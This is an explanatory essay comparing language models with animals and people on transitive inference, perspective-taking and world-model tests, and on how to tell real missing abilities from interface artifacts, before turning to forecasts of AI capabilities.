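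People have the same weakness. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 99 adults statements about the weights of nine animals and told them to answer according to the statements. People who got the animals in a shuffled order made more mistakes than people who got the true order. They also tested 22 open-weight language models, using facts such as the populations of countries. Without reasoning, models were more accurate with the true order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Reasoning first raised accuracy on the reversed order in 98 of the 110. A score of 78% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o could not make the inference.

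The 40% score is more puzzling. GPT-4o learned to choose correctly between neighbours within three to five trials of each pair and continued to do so throughout training. On new pairs from the middle of the order, such as B and F, it did no better than guessing, which would score 50%. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no transitive inference ability that generalises.

The task was run only 10 times. If the answers within a run tend to be right or wrong together, a score of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

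### A rule that nobody announced

In the feedback task, a model that has learned to pick A over B and B over C also has no proof that it should pick A over C. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the untrained pairs "fundamentally ambiguous" for a learner that does not know whether the relation is transitive. Geerts, Liu and colleagues think choosing B over F in such a task reveals a bias in how the subject learns rather than a capability in itself.

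Animals get no announcement either, and many of them choose B. Experiments by Geerts and colleagues suggest why a language model might differ. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in LLMs, on rankings of seven images. Some networks were trained on one fixed ranking, which they could store in their weights. Their training covered only neighbouring pairs, but they also did better than chance on distant pairs, and they were more accurate the further apart the two images were in the ranking.

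Other networks received a new ranking in every prompt, along with the answers for all the neighbouring pairs. They learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. Copying worked perfectly for neighbouring pairs but was useless for distant pairs like B and F. The networks learned to infer the answers for distant pairs from the prompt only when their training included such pairs or when they had first been trained to fit straight lines.

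Two other studies support the first result. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small networks only on comparisons between neighbouring items and found that their internal representations of the items lined up in rank order. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) reports that language models given extra training on rankings of sports teams did better on pairs of teams that were further apart in the ranking.

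A monkey's brain changes as the monkey earns rewards, which is more like training a network than prompting one. GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed, so it could not gradually build up a value for each word. It could have looked up earlier trials and copied their answers, which would produce the pattern that Rane and colleagues found. However, Geerts and colleagues' experiments used networks with only two layers, so they are weak evidence of what GPT-4o did.

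Human results depend on what people are told. In *Schema-driven facilitation of new hierarchy learning in the transitive inference paradigm*, participants learned a seven-item order from feedback and got 86% of the non-neighbouring pairs right. But their task was to choose the "older" of two galaxies, and anyone who knows what "older" means knows that it is transitive. *Transitivity performance, relational hierarchy knowledge and awareness* included a group whose instructions lacked the framing that other participants got. Those in this group who did better on new pairs also recalled the order more accurately. They had apparently worked out that there was an order, whereas GPT-4o may not have inferred one.

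GPT-4o therefore seems more likely to have scored 40% because the prompt didn't say that the words were ranked. It learned the neighbouring pairs from feedback, and it could combine pairs when the prompt stated a relation between them. Repeating the 60 trials with one added sentence saying that the words have a fixed ranking would test this directly. If the score on B and F rose to around 90%, the model had only needed to be told that a ranking existed. If it stayed near 50%, the model could not assemble a ranking from separate trials, which would be a real limitation.

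### What reasoning models add

Nobody seems to have published results for a reasoning model on the feedback version of the task. Russin and colleagues tested 22 models, ten of them reasoning models, but they stated the relations in the prompt. In one problem, the model read ten statements about the heights of people with common names and had to judge whether one person was taller than another.

The pattern of errors is a clue to how a subject solves such problems. Animals usually do better on items that are further apart, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. We would expect this if they arrange the items along a mental line, where close neighbours are easy to confuse. A subject that works through the statements one at a time should do worse on distant items, because a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong.

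Russin and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. Accuracy rose with distance when the models were tested on familiar facts with no statements in the prompt, and fell with distance on the invented heights. Of the 18 models in the comparison, 15 showed this reversal. Models also needed to write more reasoning for distant pairs. Forty people showed the same reversal when they switched from an order they had memorised to new items with the relations on screen.

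The researchers then interfered with one model, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction in its activations that encoded rank made it worse at inferences about familiar facts but did not impair its reasoning from statements. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, the components that fetch information from elsewhere in the prompt, had roughly the opposite effect. Qwen3-32B can therefore make transitive inferences in two largely separate ways.

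Russin and colleagues know of no non-human animal whose accuracy falls with distance. If a reasoning model passed the feedback task but did worst on B against F, it would probably be using a method that no non-human animal is known to use. GPT-4o's accuracy rose with distance when the relations were stated, which looks more like the mental line than step-by-step reasoning.

### Guessers, knowers and rivals for food

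The second capacity is tracking what somebody else knows. In the guesser-knower test, one person, the knower, hides food in one of several containers or watches someone else hide it. The animal cannot see which container holds the food. Another person, the guesser, is out of the room or cannot see the containers during the hiding. The two people then point to different containers. An animal that understands that seeing leads to knowing should follow the knower.

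Earlier tests of this understanding in dogs had been inconclusive, but the guesser-knower test gave clearer evidence, according to *Canine perspective-taking*. Catala, Mang and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following*, tested 16 dogs and confirmed an earlier finding that dogs prefer to follow the knower. Chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, horses and pigs have also passed versions of the test, according to *Gaze following*.

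A dog could pass the test without having a concept of knowledge, because pet dogs spend years around people and may have learned to follow someone who was looking towards food. *Do dogs know what humans know?* acknowledges that no single study can settle the question.

In the food competition test, an animal can get more food by taking into account what another animal can see. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one wait on opposite sides of a room that contains two pieces of food. Both can see one piece, but a barrier hides the other from the dominant, who will take any food she sees. When the doors open, the subordinate tends to go for the hidden piece.

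*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment* reports that subordinates made this choice even before the dominant had started towards the other piece, which suggests they weren't just reacting to the dominant's movements. Some waited until the dominant had left or turned away.

That version tests whether subordinates respond to what a rival can see now. To test whether they also respond to what a rival has seen before, experimenters hide the food while the dominant either watches or does not. *Do dogs know what humans know?* recounts that subordinates stayed away from hidden food if the dominant had watched. Later work also found that chimpanzees take a rival's knowledge into account when they compete for food.

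### Stories about people who don't know

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models take a character's knowledge into account when they read a story. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog. The dog stops beside an injured person, where Mark can't see them. The model has to say whether Mark will look for the dog or call an ambulance. The correct answer is that he will look for the dog, because he doesn't know about the injured person.

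There were 500 stories of this kind, averaging 93 words. A second task used 1,000 longer stories. In half of them, a character acted on information they could not have had, and the model had to detect whether a story contained such an error. GPT-5 helped write the material, and human annotators checked it and revised about 40%. They also removed any explicit statement that the character didn't know the key fact.

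| | Predicting the next action | Judging whether a story has an error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro failed in opposite ways, which the averages in the last column don't show. GPT-4o accepted nearly every story, including 92% of the sound ones, and caught only 10% of the errors. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the errors but accepted only 28% of the sound stories.

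The most informative result came when the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to pay attention to what each character knew. Accuracy at predicting the next action rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. Yang and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the models do not understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. It is at least as plausible that the models have some of this understanding but often fail to apply it unprompted, because a reminder can't help a model use an understanding it doesn't have.

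People needed no reminder, so the failure is a real failure of performance. But the human figures come from two annotators who answered 50 questions on each task. With so few questions, their true accuracy at predicting the next action could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. A model that scores 85% after a reminder may therefore be no worse than people.

Models may also have answered by predicting how a story would usually continue. Writers seldom mention an injured stranger unless somebody is about to find him, so a model could predict that the ambulance will appear soon. To check this, an experimenter could ask whether Mark knows about the injured person. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on an older and simpler set of questions about who knows where an object is, so it might well answer correctly and still predict the wrong action.

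The title's comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than the paper's experiments. No chimpanzee took part, and the tests used written stories, which chimpanzees can't read. Yang and colleagues write that apes appear "unable to track what other apes know and believe", and treat this as a difference between humans and other animals. At least on the usual interpretation, the food competition results contradict the claim about knowledge. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* treats the food competition experiments as stronger evidence than studies in which an ape only follows another's gaze.

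Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the food competition results, and the literature doesn't support a flat statement that chimpanzees cannot infer what others know. According to *Vicarious representation*, other researchers challenged the original result, and a later study with better controls replicated it. The paper finds consensus only that whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", an ability to attribute mental states to others, depends on the definition. Ignorance also differs from false belief, so an ape could keep track of what a rival doesn't know without understanding false beliefs.

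### Games against an opponent that adapts

When tested with a story, the model is a reader. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made models compete instead, which is closer to the chimpanzee test. "Mentalization" means inferring what others believe and intend, and using this to guide one's own choices.

In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player does better by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect. The employer was a program that adjusted to the player's behaviour and took into account that the player might predict its moves. Each game lasted 150 rounds. The researchers tested 67 people and about 50 or more runs of each model. In some runs, they told the model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

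| Average points per round | Ordinary prompt | Told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people without the extra instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so with it. The models' predictions suggest that the instruction did not bring out a hidden ability. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models scored far more points with the instruction than without it.

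They may have gained by becoming harder to predict. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, so an employer that learns from experience could inspect nearly every time and be right. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to score higher. A higher score in this game therefore does not by itself show that a model is tracking what its opponent expects.

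The second game, rock-paper-scissors, is better evidence because the opponents differed in how deeply they reasoned about the player. A level 0 opponent did not consider the player's thinking, while a level 2 opponent took into account that the player would try to predict its moves. To exploit an opponent, a player has to reason one level higher. The researchers replaced the names of the three moves with letters because language models are biased towards some of the usual names.

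GPT-5 beat the human average against every kind of opponent. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Sohail and colleagues estimated each player's level of reasoning from the sequence of choices and found that GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above its opponent, even when the opponent was at level 2. People clearly did this only against level 0 opponents. DeepSeek did worse than people overall, and telling it to predict first did not significantly raise its average score.

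The conditions favoured GPT-5. People had three seconds for each move and played all three opponents in turn, for 40 rounds each. Each run of GPT-5 played only one opponent, with the past moves written in the prompt and no such time limit. Because the opponents were programs that followed fixed rules, GPT-5 could have won by working out the rule from the record of moves, without representing anybody's beliefs. The people could have done the same, though they thought they were playing against another person.

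GPT-5 did well in both games but got only 58% of Yang and colleagues' next-action questions right. This may be because a player in a competitive game has an obvious reason to think about what the opponent expects, whereas a reader has to notice that a character's ignorance matters. Reminding models about characters' knowledge improved their results, which fits this explanation. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it, but researchers could test it by turning the stories into a game in which the model scores points by anticipating a character's moves.

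## How to tell a missing world model from an interface artifact

When a model fails a test, researchers usually explain it in one of two ways. It may lack a world model, so that it doesn't represent which string reaches the food or which cup hides the ball. Or it may represent these things but be unable to show it because of an interface artifact, such as a camera that updates too rarely, a confusing prompt or a requirement that answers be too short. Someone can often remove an interface artifact by rewriting the program that connects the model to the test, but a missing world model should cause trouble in every task that depends on it.

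Some failures come from neither a missing world model nor an interface artifact. A model may fail a test because it can't count or plan a long route, which is a real weakness even if the test was designed to measure something else.

### The case for blaming the interface

People often know more than they manage to show. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that psychologists routinely allow for this when they test infants and animals, but that researchers who compare people with machines almost never do.

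One of Firestone's examples concerns image-recognition networks that gave confident labels to meaningless patterns. A person would describe one of these patterns as bars and swirls, but a network labelled it a crossword puzzle. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels that did not include "bars and swirls". When experimenters made people choose from the networks' labels, their choices agreed with the networks' more often than chance would predict. The apparent difference in how networks and people process images therefore came at least partly from the answer format.

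Adapting a test to the subject can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and that failure is much better evidence of a missing capacity than the failure to speak.

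*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. It leads researchers to overlook the help that human subjects receive. In some comparisons, the human subjects sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind a plastic screen.

Language models have been tested under similarly unequal conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people did better than models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting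 than the people had faced.

Millière and Rathkopf use the name "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always means a missing competence. They list three obstacles that can hide a competence in a language model:

- **Side demands.** The task requires something unrelated to the ability under test, such as answering in an unfamiliar format.
- **Too little computation.** Huginn, an experimental language model, can refine its internal state many times before it produces a word. One problem described someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more rounds, it favoured "glow sticks".
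- **Interference.** Small networks trained on a form of clock arithmetic developed a general method, but they kept getting new problems wrong until further training had cleared out answers they had memorised earlier.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) measured the effect of side demands on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The grammar experiment mentioned earlier used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences, and also asked it directly which was more correct, with "1" or "2" as the answer. One of their two sets of materials had 650 pairs, and they asked about each pair in both orders so a model could not do well by always answering "1".

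When Hu and Frank asked outright, the models from two of the five families, Pythia and OLMo, scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although the largest had 12 billion parameters. Comparing probabilities generally gave higher scores. Across all the models, the gap between the two methods was smaller in larger models (p = 0.046, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05). The evidence was stronger for analogy problems, where the gap was between choosing an answer and writing one (p = 0.009). The pattern is common, but there was no significant trend on a set of trick questions.

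They also tested one OLMo model at ten points during its training. It began solving analogies earlier when it could choose from a list than when it had to write the answer. Side demands therefore seem to hide the most ability in the weakest models.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works well for grammar because models are trained to assign probabilities to text. There is no equally direct way to measure whether a model knows how to get around a wall.

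### The case for a missing world model

A general ability should survive changes that leave the problem the same. Someone who can add can do it whatever color the numbers are printed in. If a model stops succeeding after a small change of format, it probably had something narrower than the general ability, like a rook that has learned a habit that works on only one tube.

A dispute about analogies shows this argument's strengths and weaknesses. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, found that scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool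 such as a Python interpreter.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that counting could explain the drop. They point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the shuffled alphabet. The argument from fragility therefore needs a change that adds no new demands for the model. Researchers can't assume that a change is harmless just because people hardly notice it.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because its models worked in exactly the format they had been trained on. The researchers turned trips between places in Manhattan into sequences that gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "east, north, north". They trained language-model-style networks from scratch to predict the next direction. The networks never received the true map, which has 4,580 intersections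 and 9,846 streets.

By ordinary measures, the networks learned the city. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem, as the researchers show with an invented version of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is seldom full.

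Vafa and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, so a network with a correct map should accept the same ones. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached.

| | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on shortest paths with simulated traffic | Trained on random walks |
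|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Score for treating routes to the same place alike (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |

An interface artifact probably doesn't explain the first two networks' failures, because the input and output were the same as in training and each detour was an ordinary legal turn. The networks seem to have learned to continue familiar kinds of route without learning how the streets connect.

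The third network handled detours very well, but its map was incoherent. When the researchers drew the map implied by its routes, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. A world model can therefore be wrong in many ways and still be good enough for a particular task.

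Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in large language models with logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. This result could more easily be an interface artifact, because judging which further clues are still possible is a less familiar task than solving a puzzle with complete clues.

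### What a single failure is worth

We can estimate how much a failure should change our minds. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Suppose we start out thinking that a system is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it. A system that lacks it fails the test 95% of the time. The interface is awkward, so a system that has the ability also fails 60% of the time. If the system fails, the probability that it lacks the ability is

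(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 61%

The failure has moved us only from 50% to 61%, because most capable systems would have failed too. Now suppose that a control shows that the interface works, and that a capable system would fail only 10% of the time. The same failure gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 90%

A pass is informative with either interface. After a pass, the probability that the system has the ability would rise to 89% with the awkward interface and 95% with the good one. A difficult interface therefore weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass, as long as systems without the ability rarely pass. In a test with two options, a system without the ability would pass half the time by guessing, so a single pass would be much weaker evidence.

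Repeating the test with the awkward interface adds less evidence than independent tests would, because if the camera caused the first failure, it will probably cause the next two as well. After three failures, the probability of a missing ability is about 61%. It would be 80% if the failures were independent.

The conclusion also depends on what someone believed before the test. Someone who thought there was only a 20% chance that the ability was missing would move to 28% after a failure with the awkward interface, and to 70% after a failure with the good one. Two people who start with different beliefs can reasonably disagree after a poor test and come much closer together after a good one. Researchers have five main ways to improve a poor test.

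### Change the interface and keep the model

If a model fails a task but passes after a change of interface, it didn't fail because it lacked the ability, provided that the new interface doesn't do part of the task. GPT-4o's choice of tools is a clear case, because it matched human performance when told to reason first, and that instruction supplied no facts about the objects. The image generator that redrew dashed lines does not meet the condition.

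Experimenters can also have people use the model's interface, as they did with the fixed list of labels. In Animal-AI, a person could steer by typing the same commands as the model, under the same limits. If people missed the ball as often as the language models did, the models' misses would be very weak evidence about how well they understand objects.

This method can't prove that an ability is missing, because someone can always propose another interface. But each sensible change to the interface that fails to help makes the artifact explanation less likely, as sign language did for Nim. Experimenters also need enough runs to tell an effect from noise, as the repeated runs in CheeseBench showed.

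### Change the model and keep the interface

If a second model passes the test through the same interface, then the interface makes success possible. The first model may still have the ability, though, because side demands lower weaker models' scores more, as Hu and Frank found. In the worked example, a strong model might fail 10% of the time and a weak model 60% of the time on the same test, even if both have the ability.

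The comparison is more informative when the models are nearly alike. Two of the Manhattan networks had the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each, but one was trained on random walks and the other on shortest paths with simulated traffic. With detours at half of all turns, the random-walk network produced valid routes 97% of the time and the other never did. Neither the test nor the network size can explain the difference, so the cause must be in the training. It could be the variety of the routes or their number, because the random-walk network trained on about three times as many.

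### Add a control with the same side demands

A good control requires everything the test requires except the ability in question. Firestone describes an experiment that comes close. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to answer questions about simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still did not do significantly better than chance after a million.

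All the questions used the same kind of drawing and had two possible answers, so a blurred image or an awkward answer format would have hurt the networks on the other questions too. Success on the control justifies a figure like 10% in the worked example and makes a missing ability the most likely explanation of the failure. The control is probably not a perfect match, since comparing two whole shapes takes more work than checking whether they touch.

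A control also can't show how far a result extends beyond the systems tested. Kim and colleagues suggested that the failure revealed a fundamental limit of feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning. And a control is useful only if the subject passes it, but Dreamer did not pass the control in the Animal-AI cup task.

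### Look inside with probes and interventions

A linear probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. In the Manhattan study, a probe on the network trained on shortest paths identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network scored only 0.10 on a test of whether it treated routes to the same place alike. Its predictions didn't consistently depend on the location information in its activations.

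Millière and Rathkopf warn that a feature researchers find inside a network may contribute little to the network's behavior. They still recommend looking inside as the most direct way to find out whether some side process is causing a failure. For example, the arithmetic networks' wrong answers alone would not have shown that the networks already had a general method.

When a probe finds nothing, the model may still contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

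Interventions provide better evidence about whether a model uses the information it contains. Researchers change something inside the model and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The essay in Asterisk describes a language model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then recommended the tower to tourists visiting Italy and answered consistently however the questions were worded, but it did not relocate anything else in Paris. The edited information evidently affected a wide range of answers. An edit can damage something else that the task needs, so a drop in performance is less informative than a specific, predicted change. Outsiders can't use either method on most commercial models.

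### Train the ability and test transfer

Researchers can also give a model a little training and see what it learns. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on a network that had learned to predict planets' orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were new to it. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned anything like Newton's laws.

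The researchers briefly trained the network further to predict the force of gravity on a planet at each point of its path. Many rules will fit a few examples, so the rule a network learns shows which rules are easy for it to learn. A network that already represented orbits in terms of forces should have learned the right rule quickly. This one predicted the forces poorly, and the law of gravity implied by its predictions was nonsensical. The law also changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

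Vafa and colleagues found similar problems with the board game Othello. Their networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, not by where the pieces were. The researchers prefer this method to ordinary probes because a network's activations may contain several descriptions of the same situation, and a probe doesn't show which one the network relies on for a new task.

Training followed by a transfer test can show whether a model ends up with a general skill or a narrow one. V-JEPA 2's trained skill at tracking hidden balls was rigid. But the method can't easily show whether the ability was there before the training. Many image-recognition networks label a cat-shaped object with elephant skin as an elephant. After training on pictures where texture didn't help, they used shape and answered "cat". Firestone takes this to mean that they could have used shape all along but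 had never needed to. The training may equally have taught them to use shape. The less training a model needs, and the further the skill transfers, the more likely that most of the ability was already in place.

### When the fault is in the vision encoder

The planet experiments also show that a world model and an interface can be hard to separate. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the network's failure to learn Newton's laws partly to how it received the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. The input didn't indicate that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, so the network had to learn this from the data.

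It did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for the best linear readout of position from the network's codes for the bins, and found that it captured 86% of the variation. When they used the readout to plot a circular orbit, they got four blurred clouds of points. The force of gravity depends on distance:

*F* ∝ 1/*r*²

A network that can't recover positions accurately can't recover the distance *r*, so it can't compute the force. Up to this point, the result looks like an interface artifact.

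Liu and colleagues then trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. The new networks predicted orbits better but still didn't learn to rely mainly on Newton's laws. What they learned depended on how many earlier positions they received.

| | Last 100 positions | Last 2 positions |
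|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the shape of the orbit (*R*²) | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| How well a probe reads the force (*R*²) | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the networks seem to have fitted an ellipse to the path and continued it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, they had too little information to fit an ellipse and computed something close to Newton's gravitational force. The amount of history is normally part of the interface, but here it determined which world model the network developed.

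The networks with the longer history also made more accurate predictions. An ellipse is a very good model of a single planet's orbit, so it would be misleading to say that these networks lacked a world model. Liu and colleagues argue that prediction isn't enough and that a system should find the laws behind the data. They speculate that only a model based on forces would cope with situations very unlike its training. Millière and Rathkopf would object to dismissing the ellipse method just because a physicist would use another one, and would ask how general the ellipse method is. Buckner warns that people can define a competence differently and mistake this for a disagreement about facts. Here, the factual question is whether the network can handle a path that is not an ellipse.

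Vision-language models raise the same problem. The vision encoder works like an interface for the language model, since it determines what information about the picture the language model receives. Experimenters still usually count the encoder as part of the model, because it comes with the model and they can't adjust it the way they adjust a prompt. In the line-tracing experiments, probes suggested that the encoder had lost some information about which dots were connected before passing its output to the language model.

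Firestone draws a similar distinction between the eye and the mind when discussing the tiny image changes that fool networks but not people. In one study, experimenters put a simulated human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still make the networks mistake a cat for a dog. These changes made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a glance. Some of the apparent difference between human and machine minds had come from their different eyes.

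A fault in a VLM's encoder can both interfere with the test and be the reason part of the world model never developed. This limits the comparison with eyesight. Someone whose sight has become blurred may pull the wrong string and still understand strings perfectly, having learned about them earlier with good eyes and hands. A VLM has had to learn about pictures through its encoder, so if the encoder never preserved which line continued where, the language model had little chance to learn about connections from pictures.

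An experimenter can bypass the encoder by describing the scene in text. If a VLM fails with a picture of tangled strings but picks the right string from a list of which points are joined, it can reason about connections that it can't perceive. But the list supplies the connections, so this success doesn't show whether the whole system could find them itself. Replacing the encoder with a better one would be a more direct test, but the language model would usually need further training to use it, and that training might also teach it about connections.

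How to describe such a failure depends on the purpose. If a company wants a robot to untangle cables using camera images, the model can't do the job, whichever part is at fault. But a researcher who wants to claim that the language model doesn't understand connection needs to show that it also fails when the information reaches it intact.

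## What failed animal tests say about future capabilities

AI systems have failed tests that rats, crows and small children pass. Some people argue that if AI cannot yet match a rat or a cat, it must be a long way from matching a person. This argument treats intelligence as a single scale with people at the top, so a system that fails at a low level can't be close to human level.

### From lizards to house cats

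The roboticist Hans Moravec put dates on the rungs. In the 1999 book *Robot*, he predicted general-purpose robots with the mental power of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. Each rung stood for an amount of computing power. Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied:

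10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second

A mouse's brain is smaller than a human's, so matching it would need less computing power. The calculation estimates when hardware could support a mouse-like or human-like mind if somebody knew how to program one, but it doesn't predict which abilities will come first.

Moravec's better-known observation suggests that machines won't gain abilities in the order animals evolved them. In *Mind Children* (1988), he noted that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests and at checkers fairly easily, while it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Evolution has refined those skills for far longer than abstract thought, so people find them effortless and underestimate how hard they are. In a 1998 paper, he compared progress in computing to a flood rising over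 a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. If that picture is right, machines should prove theorems before they can match a cat's movement and coordination.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used cats to make a stronger claim. In May 2024, he wrote that before anyone urgently works out how to control superhuman AI, researchers need "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". LeCun's argument is that a cat has a model of the physical world, lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and that a system trained on text will not acquire these. He supports it with an estimate of how much data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow through the optic nerves at about 20 million bytes per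 second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

That is about 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. However, LeCun thinks this redundancy helps make video good to learn from.

LeCun still held this position in November 2025, when he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company aiming to build AI that understands the physical world, remembers, reasons and plans. V-JEPA 2, the video model that lost track of hidden balls, came from his research programme at Meta, so this alternative to language models had not reached a cat's level either.

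### Theorems before spirals

The forecast can mean two things. One is that AI can't match people at everything until it matches them at finding hidden objects, which is true almost by definition, since people can do that too. The other, more interesting claim is that AI won't match people at difficult intellectual work until it has the abilities of a cat. That claim turned out to be false in 2026.

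*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts language models' mathematical results that year with elementary mistakes. Its examples of recent progress include computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. The Navier–Stokes problem and the original Riemann hypothesis were both among the seven Millennium Prize problems. In the same year, vision-language models still lost their place on a spiral that people could follow in under 20 seconds.

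These results came from different models than the ones that failed on the spirals, but the newest models still make similar mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found a more general reversal. They wrote 315 sets of elementary questions and tested people on them without calculators or other tools. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and best on vision (84%), while models did best on the mathematical ones and worst on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64).

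Animals evolve basic survival skills before abstract reasoning because a species that can't find food or avoid predators dies out before it could evolve the ability to do algebra. Training a model doesn't require this order. The model learns from its data and rewards, and a computer can check a proof or a program and reward the model millions of times. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers this as a plausible reason why models have improved faster at mathematics and coding than at everyday judgement.

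Passing an animal test is no more useful than failing one for ranking a model's general abilities against those of animals. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial of a radial arm maze drawn as text, but this doesn't mean it has a rat's other abilities, because nothing in its training makes those abilities develop together.

### How fast the gaps close

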